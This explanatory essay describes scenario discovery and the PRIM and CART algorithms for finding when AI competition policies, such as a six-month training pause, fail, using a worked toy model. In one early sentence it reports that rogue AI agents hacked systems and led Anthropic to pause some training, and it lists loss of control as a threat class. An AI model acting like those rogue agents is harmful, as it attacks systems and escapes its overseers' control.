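# Scenario discovery for conditions under which AI competition policies fail

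## What does it mean to search for the conditions under which an AI policy fails?

Scenario discovery is a method for finding the conditions under which a proposed policy would fail. Analysts run a simulation model thousands of times under different assumptions, mark the runs in which the policy misses its goal, and use a classification algorithm to describe what those runs have in common. The method grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and is best known for its use in water and climate planning. It could plausibly be applied next to AI competition policies, because their results depend on facts about rivals and the pace of the technology, and informed people disagree widely about both.

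Suppose that the country or developer ahead in AI capability (the leader) pauses the training of more capable models for six months so that safety research can catch up, while its closest rival (the follower) remains free to continue. The idea of a pause had serious backing in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). By early September, Anthropic, one of those companies, had stopped part of its own training after hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), then called for slower progress across the industry, though not a halt. He judged that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making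 AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Whether one expects a pause to work depends a good deal on what one believes about the follower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can safely slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power, and a country with that much more hardware can win back lost ground. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals matter little, since China needs only to concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. That argument may have weakened, because its chip counts come from a time when leading US training runs used around 100,000 processors, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions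 by 2030 if trends continue. It still depends on how China would organise its chips, which a national total does not show.

The effect of a pause also depends on how the follower responds. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that remark alongside the view of Chinese experts that both American camps want to contain China. A government that sees a pause that way has little reason to match it. Companies face a similar problem. Anthropic argued, as Quartz (2026) reported, that one laboratory stopping alone would merely change who leads. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the position to the prisoner's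 dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing although both would do better to stop together.

People also disagree about the speed of AI progress. Amodei holds that AI has advanced far faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its own successors. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that expert timelines still differ by orders of magnitude.

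Much of this dispute is about three uncertainties. Lead persistence is how long the leader stays ahead if it slows down or stops. It is measured by catch-up time, the number of months a follower at full speed needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Takeoff length is the number of months from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. In a short (fast) takeoff, a small difference in position could be decisive, so a pause puts more at risk, and the safety work done during it is also worth more. Rival intent is what the follower would do if the leader held back, from matching the restraint to racing at full speed. A pause leaves the lead roughly unchanged if the follower also pauses, but the leader can lose its lead if the follower keeps racing.

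Parrack considers several conditions that might undo the case for slowing down: China pools its computing power and the US cannot, export controls fail, or the US loses its lead by accident. Such a list is useful, but because it is drawn up by argument, it doesn't show how severe each condition must be for the policy to fail, or whether two conditions that are harmless alone could together make it fail. A systematic search is meant to answer both questions.

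### Deep uncertainty and the failure threshold

Nobody analysing AI policy has a trusted model and agreed probabilities for its inputs, so nobody can calculate the expected result of a pause by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Many writers add disagreement over which consequences matter and how much. The roll of a die is uncertain, but not deeply so, because the probabilities are known. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes governments that must act on AI although they cannot reliably predict the probability, timing or severity of the harms.

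Putting a number on a belief does not help a committee whose members hold different numbers and have no evidence that would bring them to agree, and it does not address the possibility that the model is wrong. Both problems remain even if, as some will argue, an individual can always put a number on a belief and implicitly does so by acting.

Analysts therefore start from the policy rather than the probabilities. The policy is what the decision-maker controls, in this case whether to pause and for how long. The outcome is the result the decision-maker cares about, such as the lead that remains when the pause ends. A model run is a single run of the simulation with one value for each uncertain input. The failure threshold is the outcome level beyond which a run counts as a policy failure.

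A deliberately crude model shows how these fit together. Let *C* be the catch-up time in months, *P* the length of the pause, and *e* the follower's effort as a share of full speed. The lead that remains at the end of the pause is then

*C* − *eP*.

In an invented example, the catch-up time is eight months and the pause lasts six. A follower at full speed (*e* = 1) cuts the lead to two months, and a follower at half speed cuts it to five. If the pause fails only when the follower overtakes, the threshold is zero and the pause succeeds in both runs. If the leader must keep a lead of at least three months, the pause fails in the full-speed run. The verdict on that run changes only because the decision-maker requires a larger lead. A defence ministry and a safety researcher might also measure different outcomes, with the ministry counting months of lead and the researcher counting the safety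 work completed.

The formula also leaves out takeoff length. If the follower's AI begins to automate engineering halfway through a six-month pause, the follower's work speeds up, and the leader can lose more than six months of lead. No choice of *C* and *e* will settle this disagreement, because it is about the model itself. Analysts can run a second model and see whether the policy fails under the same conditions.

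An absolute threshold can mark the pause as a failure even in futures where every option turns out badly and carrying on would have been worse. That label is of little use, so analysts can instead use regret. The regret of policy *i* in future *j* is the largest value *u*(*k*, *j*) that any available policy *k* achieves in that future, minus *u*(*i*, *j*), the value of policy *i*. A run fails when the regret exceeds a set amount.

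### Robust Decision Making

Scenario discovery is one step in Robust Decision Making, a larger procedure that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND in the early 2000s. The procedure has roots in an earlier dispute at RAND over the usefulness of computer simulations of combat, into which the institute put a lot of effort in the early 1980s. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force set out on the two-month voyage south, sceptics at RAND dared the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics questioned what use such insight could be.

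Robust Decision Making is, in effect, a late reply to sceptics of simulation. A simulation that cannot forecast a war may still show the assumptions under which a particular fleet gets into trouble, which can help a planner decide which ships to send. In 1993 Steven Bankes of RAND called this use of models exploratory modelling, as distinct from combining all known facts into one validated model that can substitute for the real system.

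The procedure is iterative. The parties settle what they want, what they can do and what they do not know, and they propose a policy. Analysts run the policy through the model over a wide range of assumptions, without first ranking those assumptions by likelihood. In the scenario-discovery step, they look for the conditions under which the policy fails. Then they revise the policy to address those failures and run it again. For example, if a six-month pause fails against a fast follower, they might revise it to end early if the follower crosses an observable threshold.

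An early application to climate policy compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both together, and neither, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. The analysts kept only combinations of inputs with which the model reproduced the historical record from 1950 to 2000, and they assembled 1,611 of them. The resulting projections of mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidy proved robust on two tests, with low regret over a wide range of futures and the smallest regret in the worst case. AI competition has no fifty-year record against which to screen a model, so it would be harder to narrow the range of admissible assumptions.

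Analysts return to probabilities at the end of the process, but only to judge whether failure is likely enough to change the choice of policy. Suppose they have found the region of assumptions in which the pause fails. Compared with carrying on, the pause gains *G* outside that region and loses *L* inside it. The pause is better on average as long as the probability of the region is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is three times the gain, the break-even probability is one quarter. Two advisers who put the probability at 10 and 20 per cent would both choose the pause, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. An adviser who puts it at 40 per cent would choose to carry on, but the three would then be arguing about a single number.

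### Forecasts and scenarios chosen in advance

A government that plans from forecasts prepares for what forecasters consider most likely. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The UK's preparations did not account for the asymptomatic transmission that defined COVID-19. Forecasts are still useful, for example for judging how likely the conditions for a policy's failure are once analysts have found them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises using forecasts to structure a range of scenarios rather than building a policy around a single estimate.

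The more familiar way to handle such a range is to write scenarios in advance. Anthropic has published two for US–Chinese competition in 2028, and *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes five from the UK Government Office for Science. But the writers decide what will vary before anyone knows which differences matter to the policy. Mengesha and colleagues note that twelve of the fifteen planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used concerned terrorism, and that the resulting list of needs was also skewed toward terrorism.

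Scenario discovery derives scenarios from what *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls vulnerable cases, which are combinations of uncertain inputs under which the policy misses its performance requirement. An algorithm looks for a short description of these cases. The usual choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which trims the space of inputs step by step until mostly failing runs remain. The result is a box, a set of ranges on a few inputs. In the crude model above, with a six-month pause and a threshold of zero, the policy fails in every run with a catch-up time under four months and a follower's effort above two thirds, and that pair of ranges is a box. The boxes for a policy, or other regions in which it fails, make up its vulnerability map. A three-month pause would have a different map, so the scenarios are specific to the policy. The analyst still has to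 choose the model, the inputs and how far each input may range.

### Proposals and first attempts in AI governance

Proposals to use these methods in AI governance have come mostly from individual researchers writing on online forums. One set of articles, which grew out of a 2022 talk in Berlin, recommends building an agent-based model, in which simulated governments, companies and users each follow their own rules. An optimisation routine would then search the model for promising policies, and analysts would explore the conditions under which those policies fail. The articles outline how this might work for AI fairness and existential risk, and describe these outlines as rough and preliminary.

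A project proposal from 2026 is more specific about tools, naming PRIM and the EMA Workbench, an open-source package that runs a model over many combinations of inputs and helps analyse the results. Think tanks would adapt a common model to their own policies, perhaps with help from a consultancy. The proposal acknowledges that if all of them relied on one flawed model, organisations that now make independent mistakes might start to make the same ones. Its author had not yet seen any computational exploratory modelling in AI governance.

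That still appears to be true of AI competition in early December 2026, although two projects from the same year come close. Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of Robust Decision Making to government preparedness for AI crises, and they remark that testing capabilities across many possible futures has "yet to be applied seriously to AI". They consider four classes of threat: concentration of power, loss of control, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyber attacks. They divide each class into eight types of scenario using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended. They then rate by hand whether a given government capability would apply, could be deployed in time, would be necessary and would work.

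Most of the decision rules tried in the pilot produced nearly the same ranking of capabilities, which would help governments that cannot agree on how much risk to accept. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the team treats the ranking as tentative. The pilot did not use simulation, so it has no model runs to classify. Yes-or-no dimensions also cannot show where on a continuous scale, such as catch-up time, a policy begins to fail.

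The other project, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), works at a much larger scale. It uses a language model to rewrite and evaluate scenarios in bulk, which would be impractical by hand. But the scenarios are text and PRIM needs numerical inputs, so someone would have to extract numbers from the stories before PRIM could identify a region where the policy fails. The nearest precedent with completed numerical runs is outside AI, in a Dutch security policy study of arms races.

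## How does PRIM find the failing runs?

Friedman and Fisher introduced PRIM in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) as a general data analysis tool. It finds regions of a data set where some output is much higher than average and describes each region with simple rules about the inputs. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert adapted the algorithm to policy analysis at RAND and published their version in 2010. They gave each failing run an output of one and each successful run zero, so the average output in a region is the share of its runs that fail.

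Bryant and Lempert tried the method on a proposal that a quarter of American electricity and motor fuel should come from renewable sources by 2025. They used 882 runs of an economic model with nine uncertain inputs to look for the conditions under which the policy would cost too much, according to *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016). Later researchers have reused these data to check new software, so there are published results for a real model as well as for toy ones, though the steps are easier to follow on a toy model.

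### A six-month pause with three unknowns

In this invented example, the leader pauses for six months and three quantities are uncertain. Catch-up time *C* ranges from 0 to 12 months, and takeoff length *T* from 6 to 36 months. The follower's effort during the pause, written *r* here and *e* earlier, ranges from 0 to 1. All three are uniformly distributed and independent.

The pause fails if the follower overtakes or if researchers do too little safety work. As before, the follower overtakes if its gain of 6*r* months exceeds *C*. Researchers can work during both the pause and the takeoff that follows, so they have *T* + 6 months. If they need 18 months, the pause fails whenever *T* is below 12.

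The follower gains three months on average, and the catch-up time is spread evenly over twelve months, so the follower overtakes in 25% of cases. The takeoff is too short in 20%. Both happen in 5%, so the pause fails in 40% of cases.

The two inequalities already describe every failure in this small model, so finding the failures doesn't require an algorithm. The model is a good check on PRIM because any error in the boxes is easy to see. A realistic model might require an algorithm, because it could have dozens of inputs and no formula that gives the conditions for failure.

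### Sampling and marking the runs

The analysts first decide which combinations of inputs to run. Most studies use Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of every input evenly, however many inputs there are. For 1,800 runs, the analysts divide the range of each input into 1,800 equal intervals and draw one value from each interval. They then combine the values at random, so that each run has one value of *C*, one of *T* and one of *r*. A regular grid with ten values for each of three inputs would take 1,000 runs but test only ten different catch-up times, and with twenty inputs it would need 10²⁰ runs.

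The sample of runs doesn't cover every combination of inputs, and the gaps grow as inputs are added. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* uses a rule of thumb that scores a sample as *n*^(1/*k*), where *n* is the number of runs and *k* the number of inputs. The score should be at least 1.5 to 3. The renewable-energy data score 2.1. A model of AI competition with twenty inputs would need about 3,300 runs to score 1.5, but over a million to score 2. The range is a matter of judgement. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also worked with 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain inputs, which score only 1.2. If the model is slow, analysts can replace it with a faster approximation, or start with a small sample and add runs near the edges of the boxes they find.

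They then mark each run as a failure or a success. About 720 of the 1,800 runs in the example would fail. This count and those below are averages, so an actual sample would differ a little. Marking runs this way loses information about how badly each one failed. A follower that overtakes by a day counts the same as one that overtakes by five months, which is one more reason to choose the failure threshold with care.

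### Peeling and pasting

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and then shrinks it. At each step, it tests cutting a small share of the runs from the bottom or the top of each input's range, so three numerical inputs give six possible cuts. PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failing runs in the box, then repeats the process with the smaller box. The manual page for *sdprim*, part of Bryant's sdtoolkit software, gives a default cut of 10% of the runs. The default for EMA Workbench's *prim* is 5%.

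With a 10% cut, these are the options at the first step of the example:

| Runs removed | Share of them that fail | Share of the remaining runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| *C* above 10.8 months | 20% | 42.2% |
| *r* below 0.1 | 22% | 42.0% |
| *T* above 33 months | 25% | 41.7% |
| *r* above 0.9 | 58% | 38.0% |
| *C* below 1.2 months | 92% | 34.2% |
| *T* below 9 months | 100% | 33.3% |

PRIM therefore trims the runs with the highest values of *C* first. In those runs, the follower is so far behind that the pause can fail only if takeoff is short.

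With an unlimited number of runs, the first seven peels would all come from the top of *C*, because no follower can gain more than six months during the pause. These peels would lower the upper edge to 5.7 months. The top of the range would then include some runs in which a fast follower overtakes, so the eighth peel would come from the bottom of *r* instead.

If each peel removes a share α of the runs in the box, (1 − α)^*L* of the original sample remains after *L* peels. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) uses this relation to fix the number of peels in advance. PRIM stops when the box reaches a minimum size. If the minimum is 5% of the sample, PRIM can make 28 peels of 10%, while an algorithm that halved the data at each step could make only four cuts. The "patient" in PRIM's name refers to this gradual peeling, which Friedman and Fisher contrasted with the greedy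 strategies of most similar methods. PRIM is still greedy in that it takes the best immediate cut without looking ahead, but each cut is small, so a poor one does less damage and later cuts can make up for it.

Very small peels can also make PRIM's choice of cut less reliable, because chance has more effect on comparisons between small groups of runs. In the first step of the example, each possible cut removes 180 runs. About 36 of those runs fail if the cut is at the top of *C*, 40 if it is at the bottom of *r* and 45 if it is at the top of *T*. In a real sample, each count could easily be off by five, so PRIM might trim *r* or *T* first. Trimming *r* early does little harm, since a useful box restricts *r* anyway, but an early cut to *T* could leave the box with a pointless restriction, such as a takeoff length under 33 months.

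The rule for choosing a cut also needs care when some inputs are categories, because PRIM can remove a whole category in one cut. Suppose the model recorded rival intent as one of three types, each present in a third of the runs, and runs with the mildest type failed 30% of the time. Removing that type would raise the failing share from 40% to 45%, which is higher than the 42.2% from trimming *C*, but it would discard a quarter of the failing runs, whereas trimming *C* would discard only a twentieth.

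Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested Friedman and Fisher's suggestion to divide the gain in the failing share by the number of runs removed. Under this rule, PRIM trims *C*, because that gains 2.2 percentage points by removing a tenth of the runs, compared with 5 points for removing a third. The change made almost no difference on the renewable-energy data, which have only continuous inputs. On the European energy model, which mixes numbers and categories, the original rule mostly cut whole categories, and dividing by the runs removed gave clearly better boxes. EMA Workbench now does this by default. It also seems right for AI competition, since analysts may find it easier to list types of rival intent than to put intent on a scale.

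After peeling, PRIM tries to move each edge of the box back outwards and keeps the change if the share of failing runs rises. This step, called pasting, is useful because later peels may show that an early cut was wrong. Suppose an early peel removed runs with a follower's effort between 0.4 and 0.5, when the box still held catch-up times of ten months. Most of those runs were successes. If later peels bring the catch-up time below two months, every run in that band of effort is a failure, and PRIM can put the band back. Pasting is a refinement, and *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* leaves it out of its analysis.

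### Choosing a box

Every peel produces a box, and the whole series of boxes is the peeling trajectory. Boxes early in the series contain most of the failing runs but also many successful ones. Late boxes contain almost nothing but failures, and miss most of the failures elsewhere. Two measures describe this trade-off. If a box contains *n* runs, of which *f* fail, and the whole sample contains *F* failing runs, then

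coverage = *f* / *F*

density = *f* / *n*.

In machine learning, coverage is called recall and density is called precision, as the lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) points out. A third measure is interpretability, which is how easily someone can understand the box. Analysts usually measure it by counting the inputs that the box restricts, and fewer is better. This is crude, because an obscure technical parameter counts the same as something a minister already follows in the news.

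The table shows four boxes for the example, none of which restricts *T*. Their edges are round values chosen to make the arithmetic exact, not the output of running PRIM.

| Box | Restricted inputs | Runs in the box | Failing runs | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 1,800 | 720 | 40% | 100% |
| *C* below 6 | 1 | 900 | 540 | 60% | 75% |
| *C* below 4, *r* above 1/3 | 2 | 400 | 360 | 90% | 50% |
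| *C* below 3, *r* above 1/2 | 2 | 225 | 225 | 100% | 31% |

An analyst can discard some boxes without knowing anything about the decision. The box given as an illustration earlier, a catch-up time under four months with an effort above two thirds, also has a density of 100%, but its coverage is only 28%. The last box in the table has the same density and is just as simple, but it contains more of the failures, so the analyst can discard the earlier one.

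PRIM leaves the choice among the boxes in the table to the user. Bryant (2009) notes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that improving one of coverage, density and interpretability usually worsens another, and that no single formula combines them for every purpose. A government that wanted a trigger for ending the pause might prefer the densest box, because a false alarm would mean giving up a pause that was working. A government that wanted to know how exposed it was would care more about coverage. The middle box, with a density of 90% and a coverage of 50%, is a reasonable compromise. Choosing the densest box instead would raise density by 10 points but lower coverage by 19.

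A density of 90% means that 90% of the runs in the box failed. This is not the same as a 90% chance of failure, because the analysts chose which runs to make and spread them evenly. Coverage depends even more on that choice. If the analysts had let catch-up time range up to 24 months rather than 12, with the same policy and the same follower, the share of failing runs would fall from 40% to 30%. The density of the middle box would stay at 90%, but its coverage would drop from 50% to 33%, because the wider range halves the number of runs in the box while the number that fail through a short takeoff stays the same.

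### Removing the box and searching again

The middle box misses half of the failures. To find more of them, analysts remove the box's 400 runs from the sample and run PRIM again on the other 1,400, a step called covering. Of those 1,400 runs, 360 fail, and in most of these failures the takeoff is too short.

With unlimited runs and 10% peels, the second search would remove the highest values of takeoff length, *T*, sixteen times in a row and stop at 11.6 months. It would miss the true edge of 12 months because an edge can fall only where a peel ends. Smaller peels would usually get closer. With the edge at 12 months, the second box contains 280 of the remaining runs, all of which fail.

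| Box | Runs in the box | Failing runs | Density | Coverage of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* below 4, *r* above 1/3 | 400 | 360 | 90% | 50% |
| *T* below 12, among the remaining runs | 280 | 280 | 100% | 39% |
| Both together | 680 | 640 | 94% | 89% |

The density of a second box normally applies only to the runs that were left when PRIM found it. That makes no difference here, because a takeoff under 12 months makes the pause fail whatever the follower does. In a more complicated model, the second rule could be much less accurate across the whole sample, so an analyst who dropped "among the remaining runs" would mislead the reader.

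Alternatively, EMA Workbench can keep the runs from the first box in the sample but stop counting them as failures. In the example, the box with *T* below 12 would then have a density of 78%, since 80 of its 360 runs also lie in the first box. This makes PRIM less likely to find the same failures twice, but it can make a good rule look worse than it is.

Covering sometimes finds no useful box after the first. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial that repeats the analysis of the renewable-energy data, finds a first box that contains 68 of the 89 costly runs. The other 21 are scattered among the 787 runs outside it. A second search finds a box with a density of only 35%, below the 80% that the tutorial requires, so the final map has a single box and leaves 24% of the costly runs unexplained.

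When a policy can fail in different ways, analysts may prefer to run PRIM separately for each type of failure. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to methods for planning under uncertainty, describes this as a way to avoid combining different measures of performance. It works well for the pause. Measured only against the 450 runs in which the follower overtakes, the box with *C* below 4 and *r* above 1/3 has a coverage of 78%, rather than 50%, and a density of 88%. The box with *T* below 12 contains every run with too little safety work and no others. With separate searches, the minister can see what goes wrong as well as when. However, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that the boxes can overlap, and overlaps are awkward to describe.

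### Testing whether a restriction matters

PRIM will find boxes even in noise, because some cut always looks best. Bryant and Lempert added two tests to help analysts decide which restrictions to keep.

The resampling test checks whether PRIM would restrict the same inputs if the sample had been slightly different. sdtoolkit runs the algorithm ten more times, each time on a random half of the runs. From each new series of boxes, it picks the box whose coverage is closest to the original box's and records which inputs that box restricts, then does the same for density. If PRIM restricts an input in nearly every repetition, that restriction is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

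The quasi-p-value test looks at one restriction at a time. Take a box with *n* runs, of which *f* fail. Remove one restriction, so that the box grows, and let *q* be the share of runs that fail in the larger box. The question is whether the smaller box could have such a high density by luck. Kwakkel, in *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim*, implements this as a one-sided binomial test:

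quasi-p-value = Pr(*X* ≥ *f*),

where *X* is the number of failures in *n* independent draws, each of which fails with probability *q*. A small value means that the restriction probably does some work.

In the middle box of the pause example, removing the limit on the follower's effort would increase the number of runs from 400 to 600 and lower the density from 90% to 73%. The chance of seeing 360 or more failures in 400 draws at a rate of 73% is far below one in a million, so the limit stays. Suppose an early peel had, by chance, added the condition that *T* is below 33 months. The box would have 360 runs with 325 failures, a density of 90.3%, compared with 90% without the condition. The quasi-p-value would be close to one half, so an analyst should drop the condition.

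The renewable-energy data provide a less tidy case. The box that the tutorial first considers has a coverage of 75%, a density of 77% and four restricted inputs:

| Restriction | Repetitions that restrict the same input | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost biomass supply below 756 million tons | 10 of 10 | 0.000005 |
| Transport demand responds weakly to price | 10 of 10 | below 0.000001 |
| Backstop price of biomass above $150 a ton | 10 of 10 | below 0.000001 |
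| Biofuel production cost above about $73 a unit | 9 of 10 | 0.157 |

The two tests give different results for production cost. PRIM restricts it in nine out of ten repetitions, but the quasi-p-value is high enough that the improvement could be luck. The restriction removes only about the cheapest twelfth of the cost range, so it improves the box only a little. Without it, the box grows from 87 runs to 95, and only one of the eight extra runs is costly. The tutorial drops the restriction. Density falls to 72%, coverage rises slightly to 76%, and the scenario becomes simpler: the policy costs too much if cheap biomass is scarce, the backup supply is expensive and drivers don't cut back much when prices rise.

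That seems a good trade, but the quasi-p-value alone doesn't justify it. It doesn't come from an ordinary significance test. PRIM chose each edge because it looked good in the same runs used for the test, so the test overstates the restriction's significance. The result also depends on how many runs the analysts do. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, the quasi-p-value for production cost would fall from 0.157 to about 0.0002, although the restriction would still add only five points of density. With a fast model, analysts can do enough runs for almost any restriction to pass, so the size of the gain in density is then a better guide than the p-value.

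Resampling can't reveal errors in the model, because the random halves all come from one sample of runs from the same model. If the model wrongly assumed that export controls had no effect on a follower's speed, for example, every repetition would produce the same wrong box. Neither test can replace the analyst's judgement about whether a restriction makes sense, and *Scenario discovery* warns students not to let the modelling remove judgement from the process.

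### Reading the map

The vulnerability map for the six-month pause has two boxes, and a minister could use them as two sentences:

- The pause will usually fail if the rival could catch up in under four months and keeps working at more than a third of full speed.
- It will always fail if less than a year separates AI that automates AI engineering from AI that surpasses the top human experts.

"Usually" means in nine runs out of ten, and "always" means in every run. Both words describe only the model's results, and the minister should be told that too.

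The two sentences leave out 80 of the 720 failures. In half of these, the follower works at less than a third of full speed but started less than two months behind. In the other half, the follower works at more than two thirds of full speed and makes up a gap of four to six months. The sentences also wrongly include 40 runs in which a follower overtakes in neither case and the takeoff is long enough. These errors occur because the true boundary, *C* = 6*r*, is a slanted line, while the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. Other methods can follow a slanted boundary, but they are less simple.

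A map is most useful for comparing one policy with another. Suppose the government also considers pauses of three and nine months. Under the same assumptions, the policy fails in 39% of runs with a three-month pause, 40% with six months and 44% with nine. The total changes little, but the reasons for failure change substantially. Lengthening the pause from three months to nine raises the share of runs in which the follower overtakes from 12.5% to 37.5%, and lowers the share in which safety work falls short from 30% to 10%. A government that trusts its lead but fears a fast takeoff should therefore prefer the longer pause, and one that suspects the follower is close behind should prefer the shorter. If it is unsure which describes its position, it can also use the map to see why finding out matters and to get a first idea of what intelligence to look for.

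## Which other classification methods can find the failing runs?

Two PRIM boxes described most of the failures in the pause example, but the method has weaknesses. It builds one box at a time, can't follow a slanted boundary, can add pointless restrictions, needs many runs when there are many inputs, and treats every failure alike. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each weakness, though these have not always beaten PRIM in tests.

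### Dividing all the runs at once

Classification and Regression Trees (CART), a method that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, divides the whole sample instead of shrinking one box. CART tries every possible cut on every input and keeps the one that best separates failures from successes. It then does the same within each of the two parts, and continues until the parts are too small or too uniform to divide. Each final part, called a leaf, is a box because the cuts leading to it set ranges on the inputs. Analysts count a leaf as a failing box if enough of its runs fail.

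CART usually measures separation by Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the runs in a group fail, the group's impurity is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)².

This is zero when all the runs have the same result and one half when they are evenly split. CART picks the cut that leaves the lowest average impurity, weighting each part by its size. In the pause example 40% of the runs fail, so the impurity starts at 0.48. These are the best available cuts on each input:

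| Cut | Average impurity afterwards |
|---|---|
| Takeoff length *T* at 12 months | 0.30 |
| Catch-up time *C* at 3.8 months | 0.37 |
| Follower's effort *r* at 0.5 | 0.46 |

CART therefore starts with the takeoff rule, which PRIM found only in its second search. It places the edge almost exactly at 12 months because it can cut between any two neighbouring runs, while PRIM can cut only where a peel ends. Among the runs with longer takeoffs, the next cuts isolate those with *C* below 3.8 and *r* above 0.39. Together, the two failing leaves have a coverage of 86% and a density of 97%, compared with 89% and 94% for the two PRIM boxes, so the two methods perform about equally well.

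Without a limit, though, CART would keep splitting the sample. The default in EMA Workbench's *cart* allows leaves as small as 5% of the sample, so a tree for the pause example could have up to 20 leaves. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, ter Horst (2025) ran CART on an artificial problem in which most of the cases of interest lay inside a tilted four-sided area. With the 5% limit, CART produced 15 boxes. Three of them counted as boxes of interest, with a joint coverage of 63% and a density of 89%. A limit of 1% raised these figures to 80% and 92% but also produced more and narrower boxes. Analysts can prune a tree by merging leaves that add little, but they have to decide how much to prune.

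Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared CART with PRIM in 2008. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen summarise the results as showing that neither was superior. PRIM could restrict too many inputs and sometimes put two separate regions in one box, while CART could produce more boxes than an analyst can interpret. According to ter Horst's summary, however, CART did about as well as PRIM on simple problems but worse when there were many inputs. CART also left analysts with the work of merging neighbouring boxes into usable scenarios and gave them less opportunity to trade coverage against density.

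Another complaint about PRIM is that it searches for density alone and leaves analysts to deal with coverage and interpretability afterwards. *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) treats all three as goals of the search. For example, a genetic algorithm could start with many candidate boxes, repeatedly combine and alter the better ones, and end with a set of good boxes that balance the three goals differently, leaving the analyst to choose among them.

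Some algorithms avoid that choice by combining the goals into one score and returning the box that scores highest. Arzamasov and Böhm (2021), in *REDS*, warn that the result can then depend on the range the analysts set for an input, and that range is often arbitrary. One common score is the share of all runs that fall in the box, multiplied by the difference between the box's density and the failing share of the whole sample. In the pause example, the box with *C* below 4 and *r* above 1/3 scores 0.111, and the box with *C* below 6 scores 0.100. If catch-up time could range up to 24 months instead of 12, the scores would be 0.067 and 0.075, so the algorithm would return the second box even though the pause and the follower were the same.

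### Following a slanted boundary

In 2013, Dalal and colleagues suggested rotating the inputs before running PRIM so that it can follow a slanted boundary such as *C* = 6*r*. Their method uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failing runs are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. PRIM then peels along these new axes. According to ter Horst, Dalal and colleagues reported that rotation raised the harmonic mean of coverage and density by 37% on artificial problems and by 16% on a policy model.

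Rotation would also help in the pause example, though it would not find the exact boundary. If analysts consider only the overtaking failures and rescale *C* and *r* to run from 0 to 1, the boundary leans 27 degrees from the effort axis, but the direction of greatest spread among the failing runs leans only 17 degrees. A single cut along the new axis, at *C* − 3.6*r* below 1.2, would still contain 90% of the overtaking runs with a density of 90%. The unrotated box, with *C* below 4 and *r* above 1/3, contains 78% of them with a density of 88%.

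An axis such as *C* − 3.6*r* is hard to explain to a minister, and with twenty inputs, each new axis could be a weighted sum of all twenty. Ter Horst cites an earlier study in which rotation made the scenarios more accurate but harder to communicate, and thinks the difficulty may be why few applied studies have used it. Rotating only within groups of related inputs would make the axes easier to name, but the same rotation would still apply to the whole space, so it couldn't fit a curved boundary or one that slants differently in different places.

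Oblique trees can, in principle, fit boundaries whose slant changes. They work like CART, except that each cut can use its own weighted sum of the inputs. Ter Horst tested six of these algorithms and compared the most promising with PRIM, CART and rotated PRIM, first on artificial shapes and then on a model of the European Union's energy transition. The chosen algorithm sometimes matched the older methods on coverage and density, but its scenarios were more fragmented and harder to understand. On the energy model, its long formulas amounted to little more than limits on single inputs. The six algorithms use every input in every cut, so a version limited to two or three inputs per cut might do better.

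Analysts who understand the model can often do better still by combining inputs themselves. In the pause example, they could add *C* − 6*r* as an input. The rule *C* − 6*r* < 0 isolates all 450 overtaking failures, with a density of 100% and a coverage of 62.5% of all failures. The takeoff rule accounts for the other 270, so the two rules describe the map perfectly. Unlike the weighted sum from the rotation, *C* − 6*r* also has a plain meaning, which is the lead that remains when the pause ends. Auping (2018), in *Modelling Uncertainty*, finds that PRIM works poorly on nonlinear models and makes a related suggestion to run it on quantities calculated inside the model instead of on the model's raw inputs.

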